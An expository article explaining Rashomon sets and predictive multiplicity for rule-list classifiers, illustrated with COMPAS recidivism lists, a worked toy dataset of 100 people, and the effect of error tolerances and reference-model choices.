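# Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity in rule-list classifiers

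## Rule lists and what a Rashomon set is

A rule list is a classifier made of a short sequence of if-then rules. The first rule whose condition holds determines the prediction, and a default rule at the bottom applies if none does. Researchers have built rule lists to predict whether a defendant will reoffend and whether a police search will turn up a weapon, where the people affected have good reason to ask how a prediction was made. Often, many rule lists make almost the same number of mistakes on the same data, yet they can give the same person opposite predictions. The Rashomon set is the set of all models that perform about as well as a chosen reference model, and conflict among their predictions for individual cases is called predictive multiplicity.

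### Reading a rule list

A rule list uses yes-or-no features, such as whether a person is aged 18 to 20, is male, or has more than three prior offences. Age is a number, so someone must first choose how to divide it into bands. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018) replaced the three broad age bands that came with one dataset with five, three of them for people under 26.

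A term is one feature, or several joined by "and". A rule attaches a prediction to a term, for example "if male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes". A rule list is an ordered series of rules that ends with a default rule, which applies to everyone no earlier rule matched. The length of a list is the number of its rules, including the default. Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022) count this way in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*. Angelino and colleagues leave the default out, so their "3-rule list" has length four here.

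The following list of length three comes from Mata and colleagues. It predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years.

1. If the person has a juvenile felony on record and the current charge is a felony, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person has no juvenile misdemeanours and more than three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, predict no.

A 34-year-old man with five prior offences, all committed as an adult, now faces a felony charge. He has no juvenile felony, so the first rule does not apply. The second rule applies because he has no juvenile misdemeanours and more than three priors, so the prediction is yes and the rest of the list is not used.

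Both rules above the default predict yes, so swapping them would change nobody's prediction. Order matters when the rules' predictions differ. In one of the lists that Angelino and colleagues learned from New York police stops, the first rule predicts a weapon if the reason for the stop was a suspicious object. Otherwise, the second rule predicts no weapon if the stop took place outdoors, and the default is to predict a weapon. The list therefore predicts a weapon for someone stopped outdoors over a suspicious object, but it would predict no weapon for the same person if the outdoors rule came first.

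### Counting mistakes and charging for length

A learning algorithm chooses a list by counting mistakes on past cases with known outcomes. Training error is the share of those cases that a list gets wrong. Accuracy is the share it gets right, so an error of 37.5% means an accuracy of 62.5%. Test error is the share it gets wrong among cases the algorithm never saw. Test error better predicts how a list will do on new people, because a list with enough rules can fit accidents of the training data that will not recur. Mata and colleagues trained on 6,489 people and held back 721 for testing. Angelino and colleagues split their data into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on each part once.

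To keep lists short, both groups minimise a penalised objective instead of the bare training error:

penalised objective = training error + λ × length

Here λ is a fixed penalty for each rule. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule adds as much to the objective as getting another 1% of the training cases wrong. Mata and colleagues set λ to 0.015 when they compared algorithms. At that value, an extra rule has to remove at least 98 mistakes on 6,489 people to lower the objective. Leaving the default rule out of the count subtracts λ from every list's objective, so their ranking doesn't change.

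CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), an algorithm by Angelino and colleagues, finds a rule list with the lowest penalised objective of any list built from the given terms, and proves that it is optimal. The proof does not show how many other lists come within a fraction of a percentage point of that minimum.

### What "interpretable" promises

Much of the case for rule lists rests on a comparison with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the formula secret, and the score draws on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS lists that used only age, sex and past crimes were right for 66.5% of test cases on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. The standard deviation across the ten test sets was close to two percentage points for each, so the half-point gap means very little.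 Similar accuracy is enough to support the case for rule lists, because people had assumed that the secret score must be more accurate.

Cynthia Rudin, one of the designers of CORELS, argues more broadly for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She points out that with 130 entries to type and a 1% error rate, more than half of all COMPAS surveys would contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also does not consider how serious the current crime is. A judge would see this omission at once in a readable model, but cannot correct for it without knowing about it. Rudin does not give a single definition of "interpretable" because what counts as readable varies by field. For tables of meaningful features, shortness is often a useful measure, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

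A reader can check whether the rules in the list above make sense. The second rule predicts "yes" for a man with five prior offences and a clean juvenile record. If he also had a juvenile misdemeanour, that rule would no longer cover him, and unless the first rule did, he would get the default prediction of "no", a more favourable prediction for a worse record. A defence lawyer could spot this in a minute and question it, which nobody outside the company could do with COMPAS.

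An interpretable model is meant to let anyone see how it makes predictions, which is useful but limited. Angelino and colleagues warn that their rule lists are predictive, not causal, and they leave open whether the lists are fair. A reader also cannot tell from studying one list whether another of the same length and nearly the same accuracy would have made the opposite prediction for the same case.

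### Breiman's argument, and a change of worry

Leo Breiman, a statistician known for his work on decision trees and random forests, brought the problem of rival models to wide attention. His essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001) considers a search for the best linear equation that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and generally many of the resulting equations fit within 1% of the best one. Breiman gives three such equations, and hardly any variable appears in more than one of them. He writes that each "tells a different story about which variables are important".

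Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four people give irreconcilable accounts of the same incident. He saw it in decision trees and neural networks as well as linear equations. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points, he found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

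Breiman criticized statisticians' habit of fitting one model, checking that it fits, and then drawing conclusions from it about how nature works. If two statisticians can both do this properly and reach different conclusions, a good fit is not enough to justify either conclusion.

Breiman also believed that simple models generally lose accuracy, but his own observation that a problem can have many good models may count against this. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that when there are many good models, some of them are likely to be simple. The argument requires outcomes noisy enough to produce many good models, and a class of simple models flexible enough to approximate the complicated ones. Reoffending is certainly noisy. But if a short, accurate rule list is likely to exist because there are many good models, it is unlikely to be the only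 one, which complicates the case for relying on any particular list.

For some years the concern was still about explanations. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, used the name "Rashomon set" for the models that predict nearly as well as a benchmark, and asked how much such models could rely on a particular variable, such as race. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, turned from explanations to predictions. Two models may use different variables and still classify every person in the data the same way, so that only the explanation is in dispute. But if they classify some people differently, whether someone gets bail or a loan depends on which model the developer happened to choose.

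Marx and colleagues thought this serious enough that, when equally good models conflict about a defendant, one might want to ignore the prediction for that person or even not deploy the model. In lending, a bank that refuses an applicant may owe an explanation, and an explanation drawn from one model looks much less convincing once the applicant learns that a competing model would have approved the loan.

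### Two lists for the same defendants

Much of the research on rule lists uses the COMPAS data. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014. Its reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to county criminal records up to April 2016. The file that most researchers use holds 7,214 of these people, with their age, sex, race, criminal history and current charge, and a label for whether police arrested them for a new offence within two years. A rule list trained on these data predicts the new arrest directly rather than imitating the COMPAS score.

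The data have known faults. ProPublica meant to include only people it could follow for two years, but it applied the cut-off only to those who had not reoffended, as Barenstein (2019) discovered in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. The file therefore contains 998 extra reoffenders, which raises the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Barenstein found that this hardly changes the measured accuracy of COMPAS, but it does change the baseline for judging that accuracy. A rule list containing only the default "predict no" is right for about 55% of people in the faulty file and would be right for about 64% in the corrected one. An accuracy in the mid-sixties therefore looks respectable against the faulty baseline but rather poor against the corrected one.

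A deeper objection is that a model with arrest as its label can reinforce a bias in policing, because an arrest is not a conviction and arrest rates often differ between demographic groups. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) makes this objection to re-arrest labels in general and to COMPAS specifically.

With those reservations, here is a second list that Mata and colleagues learned from the COMPAS data. It also has length three.

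1. If the person is male and has any juvenile crime on record, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 18 to 20 and has no prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, predict no.

We call this the youth list, and the earlier one, with its rule about more than three prior offences, the priors list. The priors list is 62.5% accurate and the youth list 60.9%. They have almost nothing in common. Only the youth list uses sex and age, and only the priors list uses the current charge. They give opposite predictions for 32.5% of the people.

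The 34-year-old man with five adult offences is one of them. The priors list predicts that he will reoffend, but the youth list predicts that he will not, because he has no juvenile record and is well over 20. For a 19-year-old woman with no record, the priors list predicts that she will not reoffend and the youth list predicts that she will. Either person could read the rule that decided their case and check that it was applied correctly, but they would not learn from it that another list, whose accuracy differs by less than two percentage points, makes the opposite prediction.

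Mata and colleagues do not state whether the two lists' accuracies come from training or test data. The reference list in their experiments, which CORELS found, had a training accuracy of 65.2%. If the two accuracies are also from training data, the priors list is 2.7 points less accurate than the reference list and the youth list 4.3 points less, and by a strict standard neither would count as equal to the best. A stricter standard reduces the disagreement but does not remove it. Mata and colleagues also found a list only one point less accurate than the reference list that makes the opposite prediction on 11% of the training cases.

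### The Rashomon set and predictive multiplicity

Whether the youth list counts as a serious rival therefore depends on how much accuracy one is prepared to give up. The definition of a Rashomon set states this amount explicitly, as an error tolerance. It also specifies a dataset, a reference model and a class of models, such as all rule lists of length at most three built from a given stock of terms. The set contains every model in the class whose error is no greater than the reference model's error plus the tolerance, including any model that beats the reference model.

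The reference model is usually the best model found or the one in use. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a flowchart that an emergency room already uses to judge how badly a patient is hurt. Marx and colleagues call the Rashomon set a level set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) still defines the Rashomon set around a reference model.

Predictive multiplicity exists when at least one model in the set gives at least one person a different prediction from the reference model. One person among thousands is enough, so researchers also measure its extent. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) uses bail decisions to explain the two most common measures. Ambiguity counts the people whose decision could change under some model in the set, and discrepancy counts the decisions that would change under the model whose predictions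 differ most from the reference model's.

Models in a large Rashomon set may still agree on most predictions. Singh and Castillo studied a risk tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009, using records of about 17,500 releases. They found many models of similar accuracy that agreed on individual inmates far more often than in the theoretical worst case. Their models were linear scores, so the finding does not show that rule lists agree as often. It does show that measuring disagreement requires comparing the models' predictions for each person, not just counting the models.

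## Why equally accurate rule lists can disagree

The priors list and the youth list make almost the same number of mistakes, yet they give different predictions for nearly a third of defendants. A made-up dataset, small enough to check by hand, shows how this can happen.

### A hundred people and two features

Suppose a dataset records two yes-or-no features, A and B, for 100 people, 44 of whom are positive, meaning that the outcome of interest happened. Four short rule lists predict this outcome. The A list is "if A, predict yes; otherwise, predict no". The B list has the condition "B" instead, and the A-and-B list has "A and B". The A-or-B list needs one more rule: "if A, predict yes; otherwise, if B, predict yes; otherwise, predict no".

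| Features | People | Positive | Errors of A list | Errors of A-or-B list | Errors of A-and-B list | Errors of B list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Only A | 20 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Only B | 20 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| Neither | 40 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Everyone | 100 | 44 | 30 | 32 | 32 | 34 |

The A list makes the fewest errors. No classifier that uses only these two features can make fewer, because any such classifier must give all members of a group the same prediction, and the A list gives each group its majority label.

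All four lists predict yes for people with both features and no for people with neither. They differ only on the 40 people who have exactly one feature, for whom the evidence for yes and no is nearly equal. Even the best list misclassifies 18 of them, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. The A list and the B list contradict each other on all 40, yet their error counts differ by only four.

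The near-tie lets rule lists disagree about many people while differing little in accuracy. Reversing the prediction for the 20 people with only A corrects 9 errors and introduces 11, a net increase of two. Reversing it for the 20 people with both features adds 12 errors, because it corrects only 4 and introduces 16. With an error tolerance of four points, a rival list can reverse the predictions for either or both of the nearly tied groups, but not for any other group.

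### Trading errors

When two models disagree about a person in a two-class problem, exactly one of them is wrong. The models are therefore equally accurate if each is right in half of the cases they disagree on, however many there are. With three or more classes, the models could both be wrong about the same person.

To count them, let E₀ be the training error of the reference model, E₁ that of a rival, and C the share of cases that both get wrong. Adding E₀ and E₁ counts the shared mistakes twice, and those are cases where the models agree. Every other mistake is a disagreement. So:

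disagreement = E₀ + E₁ − 2C

The A list and the B list share 12 mistakes, so they disagree about 30 + 34 − 24 = 40 people. The same formula applies to the two COMPAS lists if all the published figures describe the same people. Those lists have error rates of 37.5% and 39.1% and disagree about 32.5% of defendants, so both misclassify the same 22% or so. Where they disagree, the priors list is right about 52% of the time and the youth list about 48%.

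A limit on disagreement follows at once. A rival in the Rashomon set has an error of at most E₀ + ε, where ε is the error tolerance, and C cannot be less than zero. Therefore:

disagreement ≤ 2E₀ + ε

Marx and colleagues proved this bound on discrepancy in a slightly different way, by applying the triangle inequality to the two models' predictions and the true outcomes. If the reference model errs on 2% of cases, a model whose error rate is within one percentage point of that can disagree with it on at most 5% of cases. If the reference model errs on 35%, the limit is 71%, which rules out very little. Because a less accurate reference model allows more disagreement, Marx and colleagues recommend measuring disagreement against the best model available.

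The bound is usually loose because models make many of the same mistakes. On one version of the COMPAS data, the best linear classifier that Marx and colleagues found had a training error of 32.7%. Under the bound, a model whose error is within one point of that could disagree with it on up to 66.4% of people, but the largest disagreement they found was 17%. By the formula above, the two models were both wrong about 25% of people.

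The toy dataset shows where shared mistakes come from. Of the 20 people with both features, four are negative. A list could get those four right only by predicting no for all 20, which would make it wrong about the other 16. To reach the bound, another list would have to correct every one of the reference model's mistakes and make about as many new ones elsewhere, but correcting most mistakes this way would add too many errors.

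### Noisy outcomes

The most obvious cause of near-ties is that people with the same recorded features can have different outcomes. Whether someone reoffends depends partly on events that court files don't record, such as finding a new job. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this variation label noise, a term they also apply to clerical errors. They cite estimates that 8% to 38.5% of labels in real datasets are noisy.

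Noise brings the error rates of different models closer together. Suppose each outcome flips with probability ρ, below one half. A model with error E is now wrong if it was right and the outcome flipped, or if it was wrong and the outcome did not flip. Its expected error becomes ρ + (1 − 2ρ)E, so the gap between any two models shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ρ. If 10% of the outcomes in the toy dataset flip, the A list's expected error rises from 30% to 34% and the B list's from 34% to 37.2%. The gap falls from 4 points to 3.2, so with a tolerance of 3.5 points, the B list is outside the Rashomon set before the flips and inside it afterwards.

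Semenova, Rudin and Parr proved the general version in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*. When error is measured over the whole population rather than a sample, random label flips cannot push a model out of the Rashomon set in expectation. But they may not add any models, since there may be none just outside the error tolerance.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues tested whether Rashomon sets grow with label noise in practice by flipping up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets. They made 25 noisy versions of each dataset at each noise level and listed every near-best small decision tree for each version. A rule list is a decision tree in which one branch of every question ends immediately in a prediction. On average, both the number of near-best trees and the number of distinct classifiers among them grew with noise. The average disagreement between pairs of distinct classifiers,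 which they call pattern diversity, rose on most datasets. It stayed about the same on two, probably because those were already very noisy.

Semenova and colleagues' theory is weaker than their experiments. They proved that pattern diversity is at most 2(E₀ + ε)(1 − E₀ − ε) + 2ε, where E₀ is the best model's error rate and ε is the tolerance. With a tolerance of one percentage point, this bound is about 22% when the best model errs on 10% of cases and about 45% when it errs on 30%. Noise raises the bound, but disagreement need not rise with it, and they acknowledge that they have no matching lower bound.

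In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) examined which cases get conflicting estimates. Their models estimate a risk instead of answering yes or no, and they count a conflict when a model that performs almost equally well moves someone's estimate by at least 20 percentage points. When they spread out two generated classes of points so that the classes overlapped more, the share of points with conflicting estimates rose from 1% to 21%, mostly near the boundary between the classes. On real breast cancer data, every case with an estimated risk between 45% and 55% had a conflict. This is partly because they used logistic regression, in which a given change in the inputs' weighted sum moves the estimate most when the estimate is near 50%. The pattern still fits the toy example, where lists disagree only about people whose chances are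 close to even.

Noise can produce many good models, but Semenova, Rudin and Parr also found large Rashomon sets on clean datasets. If two classes lie far apart on some measurement, every cut-off in the gap between them gives a model that separates them perfectly. These models can hardly disagree about the people in the data, because E₀ is close to zero, but they may disagree about a new person who falls in the gap. A clean dataset can also have very few good models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* gives the example of labels generated without noise by a complicated function.

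### Interchangeable features

Breiman's three regression equations used almost entirely different variables and fitted about equally well. Similarly, a developer can often swap one term in a rule list for another with little loss of accuracy. How much the predictions change depends on how many people satisfy one term but not the other.

If A and B were true of exactly the same people, the A list and the B list would be the same classifier written in two ways. If the features differed for 5% of people, swapping one for the other in these lists would change 5% of the predictions. Strongly correlated features therefore increase the number of explanations much more than the number of conflicting predictions.

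The serious conflicts come from features that are about equally informative but flag different people. Suppose two features each predict the outcome with a 30% error rate and their mistakes are independent. Both are then wrong about 9% of people, so the formula gives a disagreement of 30 + 30 − 18 = 42%. The COMPAS lists follow this pattern. A long adult record and being under 21 both predict a new arrest, but few people aged 18 to 20 have had time to build a long adult record.

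One proposed remedy is to remove redundant features before training. Cavus and Biecek (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Balancing, Filtering, and Complexity on Predictive Multiplicity*, suggest filters that drop highly correlated variables, or variables that do not differ significantly between the classes. For a rule list, this can hide a conflict without resolving it. Deleting B from the toy dataset leaves the A list with no rival within four errors, so all the measured disagreement disappears. But 11 of the 20 people with only A are still positive, so the prediction for them is no better supported than before.

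### The cap on length

Equally accurate models can disagree even without noise if the model class is too simple for the problem. Marx and colleagues constructed an example with 100 people, 25 in each combination of two features. Everyone with exactly one of the features is positive and everyone else is negative. No linear classifier can get all four groups right. The four best each get a different group wrong. Any two of these disagree on 50 people, the maximum under the bound (2 × 25% + 0).

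A cap on length does the same to rule lists. Suppose the available terms are A, B and "A and B", and the maximum length is three. The A-or-B list is wrong about the 25 people with both features. "If A and B, predict no; otherwise, predict yes" is wrong about the 25 with neither. Two more lists within the cap are wrong about one of the remaining groups each, and nothing within the cap does better. Now allow a fourth rule:

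1. If A and B, predict no.
2. Otherwise, if A, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if B, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

This list makes no errors. Every other distinct classifier based on the two features makes at least 25, so the four-way tie and all the disagreement are gone.

A cap on the number of rules can also force a choice between groups of people, because a rule used for one group leaves one fewer for the others. Marx and colleagues name hidden groups in the data as one cause of multiplicity. Watson-Daniels and colleagues tested this idea on synthetic data in which a majority and a minority followed different patterns. When the majority was ten times as large, conflicting estimates were much more common in the minority. They used linear models, but a list of two or three rules can handle even fewer exceptions.

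Raising the maximum list length does not always help. In the noisy toy dataset, a maximum of two excludes the A-or-B list. A maximum of three adds it to the lists with nearly equal accuracy, but no list of any length makes fewer than 30 errors. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) argues that the problem gets worse in more flexible model families, and points to highly flexible models that predict well in bizarre ways.

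A complicated class of models can contain more near-optimal models than a simple class, even if they make up a smaller share of it. Semenova, Chen and colleagues calculated this share, called the Rashomon ratio, on 14 datasets and found that it fell as they let decision trees grow from one level to seven. The ratio can fall while the number of good trees rises, because the number of bad trees rises faster.

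They also argue that noise and short models tend to go together. When outcomes are noisy, a model's training error predicts its error on new cases less reliably. An analyst who checks models on held-out data will notice this and choose a simpler class, where the Rashomon ratio is higher. In their experiments on four datasets, the best tree depth fell as they added noise. Keeping the rule list short is therefore probably right for reoffending data, but near-equal lists are relatively common in that simpler class.

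### Finite data

A small lead in accuracy can be due to chance. The A list and the B list disagree on 40 people, of whom the A list classifies 22 correctly and the B list 18. If the two lists were equally accurate in the long run, a split at least this uneven would still occur in about 64% of samples.

Even a list that is more accurate for the whole population may not be the most accurate on a sample. Suppose that 55% of all people with only A are positive, so yes is the better prediction for them. In a random sample of 20 such people, fewer than half would be positive about 25% of the time, and the best list for that sample would predict no. With 2,000 such people, this would happen in fewer than one in 100,000 samples. *VAR* (2025), which presents a tool for visualising Rashomon sets, cites theoretical work showing that with finite data, several models will inevitably look equally good.

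A few unusual records can determine which of two nearly equal lists is more accurate. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) define an outlier as a case whose label no good model can predict correctly, and they note that outliers can make near-equal models vary more in their predictions for similar cases. In the toy dataset, changing two outcomes from positive to negative among the people with only A would reduce the positives in that group from 11 to 9. The A-and-B list would then be the best, with 30 errors compared with 32 for the A list.

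Singh and Castillo point out that examining a single Rashomon set can miss some of the arbitrariness in decisions, because a different training sample changes both the set and the reference model. Varying the sample is also an efficient way to find conflicting predictions. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) compared small collections of models with a set of about two million near-equal decision trees. The small collections showed almost as much ambiguity as the large set, which the paper attributes to the variety of training data and model parameters rather than the number of models.

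Randomness in training is a further source of disagreement among neural networks. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks and varied one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. On tabular data, varying the starting weights usually left fewer networks within the tolerance, but those networks disagreed more. Varying the data order or the dropout pattern gave larger Rashomon sets with less disagreement.

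An exact search such as CORELS has none of these ingredients. The near-equal rule lists exist regardless of how the search proceeds. The work of Apicella and colleagues still gives another reason not to judge disagreement by the number of models.

### Which disagreements more data would settle

With more cases, an analyst can learn which prediction is right more often for a group, but that prediction can still be wrong for some of its members. Suppose again that people with only A make up a fifth of the population and that 55% of them are positive. With enough data, an analyst could be certain that predicting yes for them is better than predicting no. The advantage is 10 percentage points within the group, or two points of overall accuracy.

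Whether more data will end the disagreement depends on the purpose of the tolerance. If the tolerance allows for uncertainty about which list is best, it should shrink as the data grow, and the list that predicts no will eventually leave the Rashomon set. If it is a loss of accuracy that the user accepts for other reasons, say three points in exchange for a simpler list, the list that predicts no will stay in the set even as the data grow. If the true share of positives is exactly 50%, both predictions are equally good, and more data cannot show that either is better.

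When models predict probabilities, data can be used to settle disagreements between them. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) take two models, find a group of people for whom their forecasts differ substantially, and compare those forecasts with the group's actual average outcome. At least one model's forecasts must be far from that average, so they correct that model, which makes it more accurate, and repeat the procedure until few substantial differences remain. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) explains that this works because data can show that a model's probabilities are wrong on average for a group, even though nobody can know an individual's true probability.

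Suppose one model gives people with only A a 70% risk and another gives them 40%. If the true average is 55%, a large enough sample will bring both forecasts close to it. A sample of 20 might not, because its average has a standard error of about 11 points. But even when both forecasts are near 55%, a rule list must still output yes or no. Two lists can therefore classify the group differently even though its risk is well estimated, and more cases of the same kind will not resolve that disagreement.

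New information about each person might reduce the disagreement. Suppose a third feature, C, divides the 20 people with only A into ten who have it, nine of them positive, and ten who do not, two of them positive. A list could predict yes for the first ten and no for the others, making 3 errors where the A list made 9. Reversing either prediction would now add at least six errors, too many for a competing list within a tolerance of four. But some of the differences between these people's outcomes will depend on events after the prediction, such as a job offer following release. Disagreement caused by such events will remain however many past cases a court collects.

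## Choosing the reference model and the error tolerance

On the toy dataset of 100 people, the A list makes 30 errors and the B list makes 34. Whether the B list counts as equally good depends on the error tolerance, and on several choices that an analyst makes before setting one. All of them appear in the formal definition of the Rashomon set:

R(ε, h₀) = { h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h₀) + ε }

H is the class of models under consideration, h₀ is the reference model, L(h) is the training error of model h, and ε is the error tolerance. Mata and colleagues use this definition for rule lists, and Marx and colleagues use the same inequality for linear classifiers. With the A list as the reference, the toy data give these sets:

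| Tolerance | Most errors allowed | Distinct classifiers in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 30 | One: A |
| 2 points | 32 | Three: A, A-and-B, A-or-B |
| 4 points | 34 | Four: A, A-and-B, A-or-B, B |

The set grows in steps. It contains the same four classifiers from a tolerance of 2 points until the tolerance reaches 12, because every other classifier built from A and B makes at least 42 errors.

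### Which rule lists are eligible

Mata and colleagues started with 155 terms from the CORELS software, kept 64 of them, and capped the list length at three. This allows at most 64² × 2³ = 32,768 ways to write a three-rule list, since the first two rules each use a term and all three predict yes or no. Using all 155 terms would raise the limit to 192,200, and adding a fourth rule with the 64 terms would raise it to about 4.2 million. If the reference model and tolerance stay the same, a larger class can add lists to the Rashomon set but can't remove any. But a larger class may also contain a better reference model, which lowers the error limit and can exclude lists that were in the set before.

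A description of the class has to be exact, and anyone who wants to reproduce the set needs the terms themselves. Mata and colleagues report keeping a term only if it was true of at least half of the people who reoffended. Taken literally, this would exclude "aged 18 to 20 with no prior offences", which appears in the youth list, because far fewer than half of reoffenders fit that description. Either the published example came from a larger set of terms or the filter worked differently than reported.

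The cut-offs for continuous features also affect which rule lists are in H. If the only cut-off for prior offences is "more than three", H excludes any list that uses "more than four", however accurate. Including that cut-off would add many near-copies of existing lists, which would increase the number of models without changing many predictions. It would also show that the prediction for someone with exactly four prior offences can depend on the analyst's choice of cut-off.

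Many algorithms require each rule to cover a minimum number of people, because the majority label in a tiny group is unreliable. In the toy data, a minimum of 25 would exclude the A-and-B list, whose first rule covers only 20 people, and the A-or-B list, whose second rule covers only the 20 people with B but not A. At a tolerance of 4 points, the set would shrink from four classifiers to two, the A list and the B list, which still disagree about 40 people.

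### The optimum or the list in use

In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 80 papers and objected that the usual definitions fix one model class, one preprocessed dataset and one loss, which hides many of a developer's choices. Their broader definition puts two models in the same Rashomon set if they differ by no more than a threshold on each of several measures, such as accuracy and fairness. This is useful when accuracy is not the only requirement, but because the definition compares models in pairs, it does not determine a single set until a reference model is chosen. With a threshold of 2 points, for example, the A-or-B list belongs with both the A list and the B list, but those two do not belong with each other.

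The two natural candidates for the reference model are the best list in the class and the list that someone uses or plans to use. Fisher and colleagues point out that the model with the lowest error in the whole population is unknown, and that their theory is simpler if the analyst fixes the reference in advance. They also show that the set around any other reference in the class contains the set around the best one, so a poor reference inflates the set. If the B list is the reference, all four toy classifiers qualify at a tolerance of zero. An auditor would find three rivals at least as accurate as the B list, but this would mainly show that the B list was a poor choice of reference.

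Marx and colleagues avoid the problem by using a linear classifier with the lowest possible training error. Any remaining disagreement cannot come from a badly fitted reference, so only a change to the data, the model class or the constraints can remove it. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* requires only that the reference perform satisfactorily. That is reasonable for large neural networks, because nobody can find their optimum, but CORELS can find the optimum for short rule lists.

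The choice of reference model can matter a great deal in practice. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained groups of 50 neural networks on medical images, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. For one type of network on abdominal scans, a statistical test could not distinguish 67% of the other networks from the reference when the reference was the first network trained, compared with 12% when it was the best of the 50.

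A reference model sets the error limit and provides the predictions with which other models may disagree. An auditor of a rule list already in use can choose a different model for each purpose. Suppose the optimal list misclassifies 34.8% of cases and the list in use misclassifies 36.3%. A tolerance of one percentage point above the error of the list in use admits lists with errors up to 37.3%, which is 2.5 points worse than the optimum. If the auditor instead sets the limit one point above the optimum, at 35.8%, they can still count how many of the lists within that limit disagree with the one in use. The list in use would exceed that limit, which is a good reason to replace it or explain why it is worth keeping.

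If finding the optimum takes too long, the search can start with a provisional reference model. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) does this for decision trees. It уses a fast heuristic to find a tree, sets a limit based on that tree's objective, and collects the trees within the limit. It can then filter them against the best tree in the collection. For example, if the heuristic tree has an objective of 0.40 and the tolerance is 5%, the search includes trees with objectives up to 0.42. If the best tree found has an objective of 0.38, the final limit drops to 0.399.

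### Plain error or penalised objective

Mata and colleagues choose as their reference the rule list with the lowest penalised objective, which adds 0.015 per rule to the training error, but their Rashomon set contains every list whose training error alone is within the tolerance. A member of the set can therefore have a lower training error than the reference. Suppose the reference has length two and an error of 35.5%, and a rival has length three and an error of 34.8%. Their objectives are 0.355 + 0.030 = 0.385 and 0.348 + 0.045 = 0.393, so CORELS selects the shorter list although it makes more mistakes.

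The rival's lead has a limit. Because no list has a lower objective than the reference,

L(h₀) − L(h) ≤ λ × (length of h − length of h₀)

When the maximum length is three, a rival can be at most 1.5 points more accurate than a reference of length two, and no more accurate than a reference of length three. With a reference of length two, a nominal tolerance of one point can therefore admit lists up to 2.5 points less accurate than the most accurate list. An analyst who has listed the whole set can fix this by making its most accurate member the new reference.

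Another solution is to use the penalised objective for both purposes. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) does this for trees, with a penalty for each leaf, the point where a branch ends in a prediction. For rule lists, this makes membership depend partly on how a list is written. With λ = 0.01, the toy objectives are 0.32 for the A list, 0.34 for A-and-B, 0.35 for A-or-B and 0.36 for B. A tolerance of 0.02 admits A-and-B but not A-or-B, although both make 32 errors. If "neither A nor B" were an available term, the A-or-B list would need only two rules: "if neither A nor B, predict no; otherwise, predict yes". Its objective would then fall to 0.34 and it would qualify, although its predictions would be the same.

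The penalised objective suits a developer who is choosing among short lists and would consider a longer one only if it were more accurate. Plain error with a cap on length seems better for judging whether a person's prediction is arbitrary. Someone refused bail has little reason to care that an equally accurate list with the opposite prediction is one rule longer.

### Additive, multiplicative and absolute tolerances

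"A tolerance of 5%" can mean several things. For example, a reference list of length three with an error of 34.8% on 6,489 people has a penalised objective of 0.393 when λ = 0.015. The table gives the highest error that a rival list may have under each of four conventions.

| Convention | Limit | Rival of length two | Rival of length three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, 2 points of plain error | 34.8% + 2 points | 36.8% | 36.8% |
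| Multiplicative, 5% of plain error | 1.05 × 34.8% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Multiplicative, 5% of penalised objective | 1.05 × 0.393 | 38.3% | 36.8% |
| Absolute, in mistakes plus charges | 2,676 | 38.2% | 36.8% |

Xin and colleagues use the third convention. Heile and colleagues use the fourth, in which the penalty for each leaf is a whole number of mistakes. For this rule list, a penalty of 0.015 per rule is about 97 mistakes on 6,489 people. The reference makes 2,258 mistakes, and its rules add 3 × 97, for a total of 2,549. Adding 5% gives 2,676. Rounding the penalty to a whole number explains the small difference between the last two rows.

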